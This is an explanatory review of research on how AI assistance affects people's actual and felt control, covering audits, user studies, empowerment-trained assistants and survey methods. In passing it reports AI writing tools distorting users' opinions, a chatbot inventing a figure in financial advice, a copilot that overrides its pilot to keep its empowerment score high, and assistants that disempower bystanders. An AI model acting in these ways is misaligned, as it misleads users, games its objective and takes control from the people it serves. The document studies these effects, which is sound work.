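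*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that the results of earlier audits were hard to reproduce and stayed valid for only a short time. An audit can therefore show that a button had little effect on one platform when it was tested, but not that this is still true. Automated accounts give researchers more control, but they often behave unlike real people.

Two audits of YouTube reached very different conclusions about its "Not interested" button. In a 2023 paper, Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic and then try to get rid of the resulting recommendations. Repeatedly clicking the button removed 88% of them from the homepage on average, but had little effect on the recommendations beside a video. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) used data from more than 20,000 volunteers and found that the button prevented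 only 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

The audits counted different outcomes. They also used different accounts: Liu and his colleagues' had watched little except one topic and clicked the button repeatedly, while those of Mozilla's volunteers had long viewing histories and rejected videos of many kinds. The difference between the results is even larger in bits. If an unwanted topic would otherwise appear on half of a person's visits, a button that prevents 88% of those appearances gives 0.19 bits of influence over whether the topic appears, and one that prevents 11% gives about 0.002 bits.

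A weak setting does not always create an illusion of control. Many people in Mozilla's survey said that YouTube's controls made no difference to their recommendations. Unlike participants trying a new feed in an experiment, they had used the platform for a long time and had plenty of chances to see unwanted videos return.

### Are the gains real?

People who say that AI has made them more capable may be right. Real gains would explain why the participants with the least support in Beacock and colleagues' study reported the largest gains, since a chatbot would give them help they lacked. Real gains could also explain some of the thumbs up in Claude's feedback data.

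One way to test this reading is to compare what people say with what they achieve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in a randomised trial published in 2025. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on some and not on others. Afterwards they estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 19% slower. The tools dated from early 2025 and later ones are far more capable, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current AI. The trial still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool has helped them.

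Evidence on personal advice is more limited. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found clear long-term benefits for psychological or social well-being. But a person could gain influence over their life without feeling better, so these trials don't settle the question.

Political writing provides the best test of both readings. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, notes or numerical rating. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their view, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of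 those they said it expressed their opinion better.

More than 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. The researchers also asked writers to rate, from 0 to 100, how acceptable they would find each kind of change.

| How the writer or text seemed to readers | Change with AI, on a 100-point scale | Acceptability to writers |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
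| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in their opinions | +4.5 | 35.0 |

The writers' gains in clarity and information were real. Further experiments found that readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and that AI writing was more persuasive when it distorted more. A writer who wants to change minds could therefore have more influence with AI than without it. But readers took away a more extreme opinion from the AI-assisted text than from the writer's own words, and most writers did not want that.

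AI also made writers sound more alike in confidence. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded among the least confident gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who already sounded very confident gained 2.6. This narrowed the gap between them by about 16 points, so readers could learn less from the text about how sure each writer was.

This evidence does not prove the writers wrong. Röttger and colleagues measured distortion by comparing the AI version with what the person had written, and an unskilled writer's paragraph may understate what they believe. In that case, a text that seems more extreme could be more accurate. Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not change how often they edited its text or preferred it. They may have thought that it still expressed their view better, or that clearer writing was worth some distortion. When the researchers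 trained systems to select less distorted versions, the unwanted changes shrank, but writers accepted the AI's text less often.

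## How AI can raise influence while felt control falls

An AI system can let people bring about more while giving them less to do, so they may feel less in control of a result they couldn't have produced alone. In several studies, people got better results but felt less in control, although better results don't always mean greater influence.

### One request, eight outcomes

Suppose an assistant can reliably arrange a room in eight ways, such as for a film, a meeting or a nap. The person makes one request, then watches the assistant move the blinds, lamps and furniture. Being able to choose reliably among eight outcomes gives the person log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for a light switch that always works. If each arrangement is something the person might want, Heitzig and Potham's measure also gives 3 bits (ignoring delay), so the gain doesn't come from useless options.

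The assistant can make quite a few mistakes and still have a higher capacity than the switch. If it gets 90% of requests right and otherwise picks one of the other seven arrangements at random, its capacity is 2.25 bits. It would have to get about 37% of requests wrong before its capacity fell to the switch's 1 bit. Many people would prefer the switch long before the assistant's error rate got that high, because the switch always does what they want.

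The switch also gives the person much better evidence of control than the assistant does. The person feels a finger move and sees the light change at once. With the assistant, they say a few words and then see a long series of movements that they didn't command one by one and couldn't have predicted in detail. The assistant is also an obvious alternative cause of those movements. Participants in Berberian and colleagues' flight task likewise felt less responsible for a manoeuvre as the computer took over more of its steps.

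The comparison depends on the time horizon. Someone who can flip the switch once a minute for ten minutes can produce 1,024 patterns of light and dark, or 10 bits. If the assistant needs the whole ten minutes to carry out one request, the person who delegates still has only 3 bits. Delegating helps a person who cares only about how the room ends up, but not one who wants to keep changing it.

A robot-arm experiment shows why better performance isn't enough to demonstrate a gain in influence. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide an arm towards a small can with a joystick. The arm's direction was a mixture of two commands:

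direction = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

As α rose from 0 to 1, participants reported less agency. Higher agency ratings correlated with longer, less efficient paths (r = 0.52). But when α was 1, participants could use the joystick only to start, stop and slow the arm. They had lost actual control over its direction, so their lower ratings were accurate. They could usually notice a difference in α of 0.2 or more, which may explain why they didn't take credit for the robot's help as people did in the assisted-dot experiment.

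The robot already had a target object. If a person could have reached only two objects with the joystick, but could have had the robot fetch any of eight on request, the same automation would have increased that person's influence from 1 bit to 3.

### Better emails that feel less like one's own

In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025) tested ResQ, an assistant that turns an incoming email into multiple-choice questions. For example, if a manager asks someone to join a committee, one question is whether they accept. The user picks answers or adds their own, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a draft that the user can edit.

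Twelve Japanese adults each answered six emails with ResQ, six with an AI they had to instruct in their own words, and six unaided. The emails were real, but the participants played the recipient. Afterwards they rated whether they felt they had written the replies (agency) and whether they felt in control of the content. Both ratings were significantly lower with ResQ than with either alternative.

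Eighteen other people rated the replies from 1 to 7, without having taken part in the writing:

| Average rating of the replies | Unaided | AI with the user's own instructions | ResQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 4.39 | 5.65 | 5.49 |
| Readability | 5.24 | 5.65 | 5.78 |
| Meeting the sender's demands | 5.19 | 5.68 | 5.88 |

Overall quality was significantly higher with ResQ than without AI, but not significantly higher than with the other AI. Raters did not find the writers significantly more likeable and kind with ResQ than without AI (p = 0.058), though a study with 12 writers could easily miss a real improvement.

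Participants also worked more efficiently with ResQ than in either of the other conditions and reported a lower workload. Miura and colleagues measured efficiency as characters of finished email per second. That measure counts text the AI wrote, so a wordier draft would raise the score even if it saved no time.

None of this shows that participants gained influence, because nobody measured what the recipients of such emails would do. Suppose a reply has to accept or decline an invitation, choose one of four dates, and say whether the meeting will be online or in person. There are 16 possible combinations, or 4 bits of information, and three clicks can specify any of them as well as a page of polite prose. Someone who would have replied anyway saves effort by clicking but gains no influence over the meeting.

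The gain could be real for someone who would not otherwise have answered. Miura and colleagues also had people use ResQ for their own email for five days and analysed interviews with eight of them. One could now reply on days when they would previously have put it off because they were tired. Another, a student, had started answering long emails immediately and was getting more tasks as a result, which was perhaps not the effect the student would have chosen.

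Three of the eight reported less agency and control, and one described becoming an editor instead of an author. The other five noticed no change, and some said they had checked the drafts carefully or replaced words they wouldn't normally use. Checking may have preserved their sense of control, or people who already felt responsible for their emails may have checked more.

People can feel less like the author of an email and still feel more capable in general. Charmaine, a participant in Beacock and colleagues' study, used AI to draft emails and prepare for meetings, and believed that male colleagues took her more seriously because of it. The researchers treated perceived agency as a broad sense of capacity, which they distinguished from the direct feeling of controlling an action. Someone could therefore report less authorship when asked in an experiment who wrote an email, yet report feeling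 more capable when interviewed about their life.

### Shaping what the machine will do

Yang and colleagues' survey about household robots suggests that people expect to still feel some control over a machine if they can set its behaviour in advance. Their statistical model predicts an agency rating of 1.5 out of 5 for a robot that runs the manufacturer's program and 2.5 for one that the user has taught by demonstration. The taught robot's rating is about halfway between those for the preprogrammed robot and a robot that the user steers.

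The description of the teachable robot also mentioned that users could take over with a controller if they disliked what it did. The higher rating may reflect that option as much as the teaching. The survey did not measure actual control, since nobody used a robot.

Teaching a robot could give its owner real influence, but an analyst would need a long enough time horizon to see it. While the robot waters the plants, an owner who is away and never intervenes has no influence over how it does so. If the calculation starts when the owner teaches the robot, it captures how the owner's choice among several watering routines affects what the robot does a week later.

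Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, studied a similar idea in a tool for making images, stories and videos. Most such tools fill in whatever the user leaves unsaid and present a polished result. Their tool, the Proactive Co-Creator, shows its assumptions before it generates anything. If someone requests a party of cats, it asks clarifying questions, displays a diagram of what it plans to include, and marks the items it has inferred. The user can change any of them or click "You Decide".

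Eight people from the researchers' own institution, Google DeepMind, used the tool for 30 minutes. They rated its effect on a scale where 1 meant diminished, 3 preserved and 5 augmented. The averages were 4.09 for agency and 3.89 for control, but 3.22 for ownership of the work and 2.75 for authorship. The clarifying questions were the only feature that all eight rated higher for agency than their usual AI tools. Four rated the diagram higher and two rated it lower.

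The study had no comparison group, and participants compared the tool with their memories of other tools. Wang and Pushkarna chose to measure only felt agency because, they argued, it doesn't reliably follow from who contributed what. To test actual control, they could have given each user one of eight target scenes and asked strangers to identify which scene each finished image was meant to show. If the strangers were right every time, each image would carry 3 bits of information about its target.

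The questions probably didn't expand what users could ask for, since a long enough written prompt could specify the same details. But the questions may have helped people use capacity they already had. One designer found that the questions exposed things they hadn't thought through. Another participant felt no ownership because, after choosing from options at every step, they no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted.

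The email and creative studies appear to disagree. Compared with an ordinary AI tool, AI-generated questions lowered agency in the email study but raised it in the creative study. This may be because ResQ's questions replaced instructions that users would have written themselves, while the creative tool's questions came after the user's own prompt and concerned choices that the AI would otherwise have made without asking. The creative study's participants were also judging a tool built by their own employer, so a controlled comparison would be needed to establish why the results differ.

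### Assistants trained to empower people

Some researchers have trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment directly. The attraction is that the assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, published an early example, in which the assistant's training reward was:

reward = ordinary task reward + c × estimate of the person's empowerment

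In one simulation, four heavy blocks trapped a person, and an AI assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that tried to infer the person's destination, treating every square as a possible destination, succeeded in only half of the trials because it sometimes pushed a block onto the destination. The empowerment-based assistant always succeeded, though the person took more steps on average to arrive.

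Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played with two AI copilots, only one of which had been trained with the empowerment term. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) later applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types.

| | Lander copilot (2020) | Coding assistant (2025) |
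|---|---|---|
| What training rewarded | Positions from which the lander could reach many others | Completing predictable code and stopping where the programmer has a choice to make |
| Task success | 33% of landings, against 17% with the other copilot | With a simulated programmer, 17.6% of problems solved, against 7.0% for the strongest alternative |
| What users said about control | 4.7 out of 7, against 3.6 | No question asked |

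The difference in control ratings for the lander was not significant after correcting for the number of questions asked. Users said the empowerment copilot made the craft more stable but left them with less control over the side thrusters. As in earlier experiments, they may have judged their control partly by how often they landed.

The lander's training also didn't measure the pilot's own influence. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random flights from each position and used the spread of their endpoints. A lander hovering high up scores well because it could go almost anywhere, even if the copilot ignores the pilot. When c was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which kept the empowerment estimate high but left the pilot with little influence and sometimes prevented a landing.

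Ellis and colleagues used effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between what a person actually tends to do and what follows. Even this was hard to calculate, so they substituted an upper limit based on how unpredictable the programmer's next piece of text was. The assistant learned to finish the code that another AI model found easy to predict and leave the rest. But a choice that is hard to predict, such as a variable's name, can make no difference, and a routine-looking line can contain a decision that the programmer ought to make.

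In a test with 18 programmers, 78% said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an ordinary one. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary one's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Its suggestions were also fewer and about half as long. The programmers may have preferred it because it interrupted them less, whether or not it gave them more influence over the program. The published results from this test don't include how many problems they solved.

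The assistant they used also had a much lower probability threshold than the one in the simulation. Ellis and colleagues trained the simulated programmer's assistant on completions to which the predicting model assigned a probability of at least 80%. For the human test the threshold was about 6%, because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. The higher success rate and the favourable opinions therefore come from two different settings.

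Helping only when needed may be another way to protect felt control. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) reports a test of a copilot that intervened selectively in the lander game. On their own, the eight people in the test landed successfully only 14% of the time. They crashed less often with the copilot, and they rated it above a standard copilot for controllability and for preserving their autonomy.

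Increasing one person's empowerment can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that moved boxes to help its user get around a small grid. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, it reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the setup.

Heitzig and Potham's proposed objective is designed to discourage such trades. It combines people's individual power scores, I, in a way that gives most weight to whoever has least. With its inequality setting at 1, the formula is:

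group power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I)

If two people have 2 bits each, the group scores 1. If an assistant raises one person to 4 bits and lowers the other to 1, the total rises from 4 bits to 5, but the group score falls to 0.83. Heitzig and Potham's paper is theoretical and includes no test of how people would feel about such an assistant.

### When refusing help makes sense

People who dislike losing felt control may turn down help that would extend their influence. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries who used a robot arm. Full automation took much less effort, but those who steered the arm themselves were more satisfied on average. Some of Miura and colleagues' participants would use ResQ for unimportant or urgent emails and write the others themselves.

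This preference can leave people worse off, but it can also be sensible. Suppose someone gets a task right 90% of the time and notices and fixes eight out of ten mistakes, for a final success rate of 98%. An assistant that is right 95% of the time does better on the first attempt, but if its user can't check the work, the final rate is still 95%. If the user could catch and fix the assistant's mistakes as often as their own, the final rate would be 99%.

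Checking an AI's output is often difficult. Sal, a medical student in Beacock and colleagues' study, asked a chatbot for investment advice and discovered only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final choice over whether to use an AI's output doesn't by itself give a person control over the action that follows. For example, someone can approve a booking without noticing that it is for the wrong day.

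Being able to take a request back matters too. If the room-arranging assistant can't take changes once it has started, the person has 3 bits of influence when making the request and none afterwards. Someone who changes their mind one time in five will end up with the wrong room one time in five, even though the assistant does exactly as they asked. Yang and colleagues' respondents were happy to let a robot water the plants by itself, but most wanted to steer it themselves when it was preparing a snack for a child with allergies, where a mistake might be impossible to undo.

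A little control can be enough to make people accept help. In a 2018 paper, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast how students had ranked on a standardised test, and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or an imperfect algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and their accuracy improved as a result.

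How far people could adjust the forecasts made little difference. If forecasts are whole percentiles, a limit of two points in either direction leaves five possible answers (2.3 bits), and a limit of ten points leaves 21 (4.4 bits). Dietvorst and his colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the forecast, but not necessarily more. Being allowed a small adjustment might also make people more willing to use a bad algorithm, and two points would seldom be enough to correct its forecasts.

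## Using the two measures together

A survey question can track people's influence only if their answers change when their actual control changes. Researchers can check this by randomly varying how much control people have and asking everyone the same question.

### Switching a setting off

Suppose a news app has a setting for how much sport it shows. Some users agree to a test in which the setting may stop working for a week. A computer disables it for half of them, chosen at random, without telling anyone which group they are in. At the end of the week, 80% of users with a working setting say they are in control of what the app shows, and so do 60% of those with a disabled one. Treating these as the hit and false alarm rates gives:

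d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.60) = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59

c = −½ × (0.84 + 0.25) = −0.55

The answers respond to control, but weakly, and people lean towards claiming it in both groups.

An ordinary survey would combine the groups and show that 70% of users feel in control. The figure would be the same if 70% of each group said so (d′ = 0), or if 95% did with a working setting and 45% without one (d′ = 1.77). The question would be useless as a measure of control in the first case and fairly good in the second. The test also needs many people. With 100 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about 8 to 32 points.

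Researchers have already run tests of this kind in neurofeedback, where people try to change a live display of their own brain activity. *A Novel Brain–Computer Interface Virtual Environment for Neurofeedback During Functional MRI* reports that 91.7% of people with normal feedback said they had control, compared with 58.3% of people whose feedback followed their brain activity less closely. These rates give a d′ of 1.17 and a c of −0.80. With only 24 participants, the gap in yes-or-no answers could be due to chance, but the two groups' average ratings of control also differed, at 5.25 and 2.25 respectively on a ten-point scale.

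In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) found no such difference among 762 American adults who browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider for choosing how popular the posts should be, and others had a placebo slider that sorted posts at random. Using the placebo raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and using the real slider had about the same effect. Both estimates are uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. Only about 30% of people moved their slider. Because they chose to do so, this comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups.

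However, each of the placebo slider's seven positions showed a different random seventh of the posts, so users had up to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits of influence over which posts they saw, but almost none over how popular those posts were. Someone who moved the slider, watched the feed change and reported feeling in control may have been right about controlling which posts they saw. Hsu and colleagues suspect that people who left the slider alone took "control" to mean being able to act, while those who used the slider took "control" to mean having changed the feed. It would be better to ask about a specific outcome, such as how much the slider changes the popularity of the posts.

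Researchers also need to check that they actually varied control. Maaz, Waroquier and colleagues (2025), in *The nature of alpha modulation through neurofeedback*, gave 60 people either real or sham feedback on alpha waves, a brain rhythm they were trying to strengthen. The rhythm grew stronger at about the same rate in both groups, and in a third group that only watched the display. In a follow-up, *Non-specific increase in alpha power during a neurofeedback session targeting its downregulation*, it grew stronger even when people were training to weaken it. In that study, the evidence favoured no difference in felt control between real and sham feedback by about seven to one. People with real feedback apparently couldn't steer the rhythm either, so this result doesn't show that the question about felt control is insensitive.

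A test on a real platform is possible if people volunteer. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube for people who had opted into the research. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four real signals or nothing, depending on the volunteer's group. When the button sent nothing, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. When it sent "Don't recommend channel", about 0.1% did. This comparison measures only actual control. To complete the test, researchers would need to ask each group the same question about felt control. Hsu and colleagues consider deceptive placebo settings on social media rarely ethical, so consent matters even for a harmless setting. Nobody should disable a privacy control or an emergency stop to see whether users notice.

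### Separating control from success

Even a clear difference between the groups may not show that people can detect control. Suppose users judge control only by whether they got what they asked for, and say they are in control 90% of the time when they did and 50% of the time when they didn't. If a working setting gives them what they want 75% of the time and a disabled one 25%, then 80% of users with the working setting and 60% of those with the disabled one will report control. These figures match the example, but here the question measures only whether users got what they asked for.

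One solution is to make success equally common in both groups. *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy* sets out a trial in which each person in the comparison group sees feedback recorded from someone in the treatment group, much as the yoked dogs received another dog's shocks. In their dot experiment, Yon and colleagues instead asked for no judgement if the dot left a ring-shaped track and repeated the trial later, so failure could not influence the answers. Matching success is harder when people want different things. An app can't reliably give one reader more sport and another less without responding to what they ask for.

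Four other tests don't depend on how often people normally succeed. The table shows how they apply to the four button examples described earlier, in which each person was wrong about what their button did.

| Test | Buttons it exposes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an unusual or unwelcome outcome | The one with the correcting device: light arrives on 95% of requests, but darkness on only 15% | Some experiments include such requests; using them to check ratings is a proposal |
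| Reverse the request, from light to darkness | The dead button: light stays at 50%. The one believed to work in reverse: light rises from 15% to 85%. The one with the correcting device: light falls only from 95% to 85% | Proposal |
| Withdraw the machine | The one with the correcting device: success falls from 95% to 85% for light but rises from 15% to 85% for darkness | Experiments have compared people with and without machine help |
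| Predict what will happen with and without a press | All four | Proposal |

The first test can work quickly. If someone uses the button with the correcting device to request darkness five times, there is an 84% chance that at least four requests will fail. With a plain working button, the chance is 0.2%. The red light in Tanaka and colleagues' finger-tapping experiment served a similar purpose by giving people a reason not to tap. For an AI that drafts emails, the unusual request might be for an email that bluntly refuses an invitation. The request should be harmless, since an assistant that turns down a dangerous one may be working as it should.

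Reversing the request reveals more, but only if the order of requests is random. Otherwise, a light change that was about to happen anyway could look like a response to the request.

Withdrawing an AI shows how much influence it was adding, but not how much a person has while using it. Someone who couldn't rearrange a room without the assistant described earlier would lose all 3 bits when it was withdrawn, but they have that influence for as long as the assistant remains available and keeps following their requests.

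Of the four tests, only prediction identifies the button believed to be weak, because that button already does what its user asks. People have to predict what happens both when they press and when they don't, because the user of the button with the correcting device is nearly right about pressing but badly wrong about not pressing.

The predictions also supply the believed probabilities needed to calculate subjective empowerment. An analyst should also compare the predictions with the facts, since the two empowerment figures match for the button believed to work in reverse. Hsu and colleagues warn that asking about expectations can change them, so the prediction questions should come after the rating of control or go to a separate group. Hsu and colleagues also suggest that auditors ask users how a feature works and compare the answers with what it does.

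### Reading a trend

If the rates from a randomised test also hold in a wider survey, they can turn its result into an estimate of how many people have control. With H as the hit rate and F as the false alarm rate:

share with control = (share reporting control − F) / (H − F)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If 80% of people with control report having it, and 60% of people without it also do, then a survey in which 70% report control implies that 50% have it. If the survey figure falls to 66%, only 30% have control, so a 4-point drop in reports means a 20-point drop in actual control. The correction also magnifies random error. In a survey of 1,000 people, a result of 70% is consistent with anything from about 36% to 64% having control, even if both reporting rates are exactly right.

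The rates at which people report control may also change over time. If those rates rose by 6 percentage points, both among people who have control and among those who don't, the survey figure would rise from 70% to 72% even if the share with control fell from 50% to 30%.

Without a measure of actual control, a rising score shows only that more people report control. They may have more control, succeed more often or have lower standards. Records of behaviour can be similarly ambiguous. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of users adopting distorted beliefs became more common in rated Claude conversations from June 2025. Conversations may have been affecting people's beliefs more, but a change in who used Claude or who rated it could produce the same trend.

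Suppose researchers know that actual control is falling. If survey scores stay level or rise, people may not have noticed the loss, and the tests above can help explain why. If scores fall too, people have probably noticed something, but it could be worse service rather than less control.

When actual control is rising but perceived control scores are falling, giving people more options may not help. They may need to see more clearly what their requests changed, as with the assistant that arranges a room, or their expectations may have grown faster than their control. Even when both measures are rising, people may be gaining options they don't want, like the useless switches.

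One proposal is to repeat the same anchoring vignettes and a small randomised test alongside each survey. The vignettes would help to detect changing standards. Suppose the share of respondents who say they have some say in government rises by 6 points, and so does the share who say this of Moses, a vignette character whose situation has not changed. The most likely explanation is that people have lowered their standard for "some say". Vignettes can't detect a shared illusion of control, but the randomised test could, at least for an app's setting, though perhaps not for a government.

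System logs are one possible source of data on actual control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using their lower limit on goal revelation to monitor how much power a system's users keep. They advise against training the system on it, because rewarding a system for its score corrupts the measurement. The measure also has the same weakness as in the swapped-wires case. With four goals, a system that always delivered one of the three the person had not chosen would score 0.42 bits, so anyone using the measure would need to report the success rate as well.

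### From one person to many

A group's influence isn't the sum of its members' individual influence. Suppose two neighbours share a staircase light with switches at the top and bottom, and flipping either switch changes the light. Each neighbour has 1 bit of empowerment over the light, but together they still have only 1 bit, because the light is either on or off. If a safe-deposit box needs two keys, neither key holder can open it while the other does nothing, so each has 0 bits, but together they have 1. In a survey, the neighbours would report feeling in control of the light and the key holders would report feeling powerless over the box, although each pair has the same joint influence.

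The same problem affects experiments. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 council flats, and a chatbot improves everyone's application. Anyone who gave up the chatbot would fall behind the rest, so researchers who withdrew it from a few people at random would conclude that it had given them real influence. Yet the applicants as a group would still get 10 flats and have no more say over how many the council builds. This could explain why Beacock and colleagues found that people felt more capable personally but rarely more able to change institutions.

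To measure collective influence, researchers can vary how much control whole communities have. In an experiment published in 2010, the economist Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects either by direct vote or at meetings of representatives. Villagers were much more satisfied after a direct vote, but the method of choosing had far less effect on which projects they got. Satisfaction differs from perceived control, but a similar experiment could ask residents how much say they felt they had and compare their answers with how closely the projects followed their votes.

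A survey of an AI's users would also miss its effects on everyone else. In Yang and colleagues' simulated grids, where an assistant moved boxes for its user, harm to the bystander depended heavily on the assistant's objective. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of grids if it tried to infer its user's goal, compared with 27% if it maximised the user's empowerment. An assistant could also do harm by failing to act. In one grid, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because that would not have helped its user.

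Another assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 grids where serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, it raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the others. But users reached their goals less often, and the assistant had to know what actions the bystander could take, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

Unlike a simple sum, Heitzig and Potham's group score treats some losses to one person as too large for any gain to another to offset. For example, suppose their inequality setting is 1 and two people start with 2 bits of power each. If one falls below 1 bit, no gain to the other can return the group score to its starting level. But the score combines only individual power, so it doesn't separately count what people could achieve by coordinating.

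*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the Human Agency Scale, which Shao and colleagues used to record how much human involvement workers want in 844 tasks across 104 occupations. The scale measures what workers want, not how much control they feel they have or actually have. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) links its indicators to practices such as requiring human oversight at set points in an AI agent's work. These checkpoints give people influence only if their objections change what happens next. An auditor could test this by having reviewers reject some harmless outputs at random.

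*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes closest to an indicator for a whole society, with a scale from 0 for no meaningful human agency to 1 for strong human influence. The scale is a conceptual shorthand, not a measurement, and does not specify how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. A low score in one year would therefore not show permanent loss. Researchers would also have to test whether people could still take decisions back, for example by having a public office periodically handle a sample of its cases without AI.
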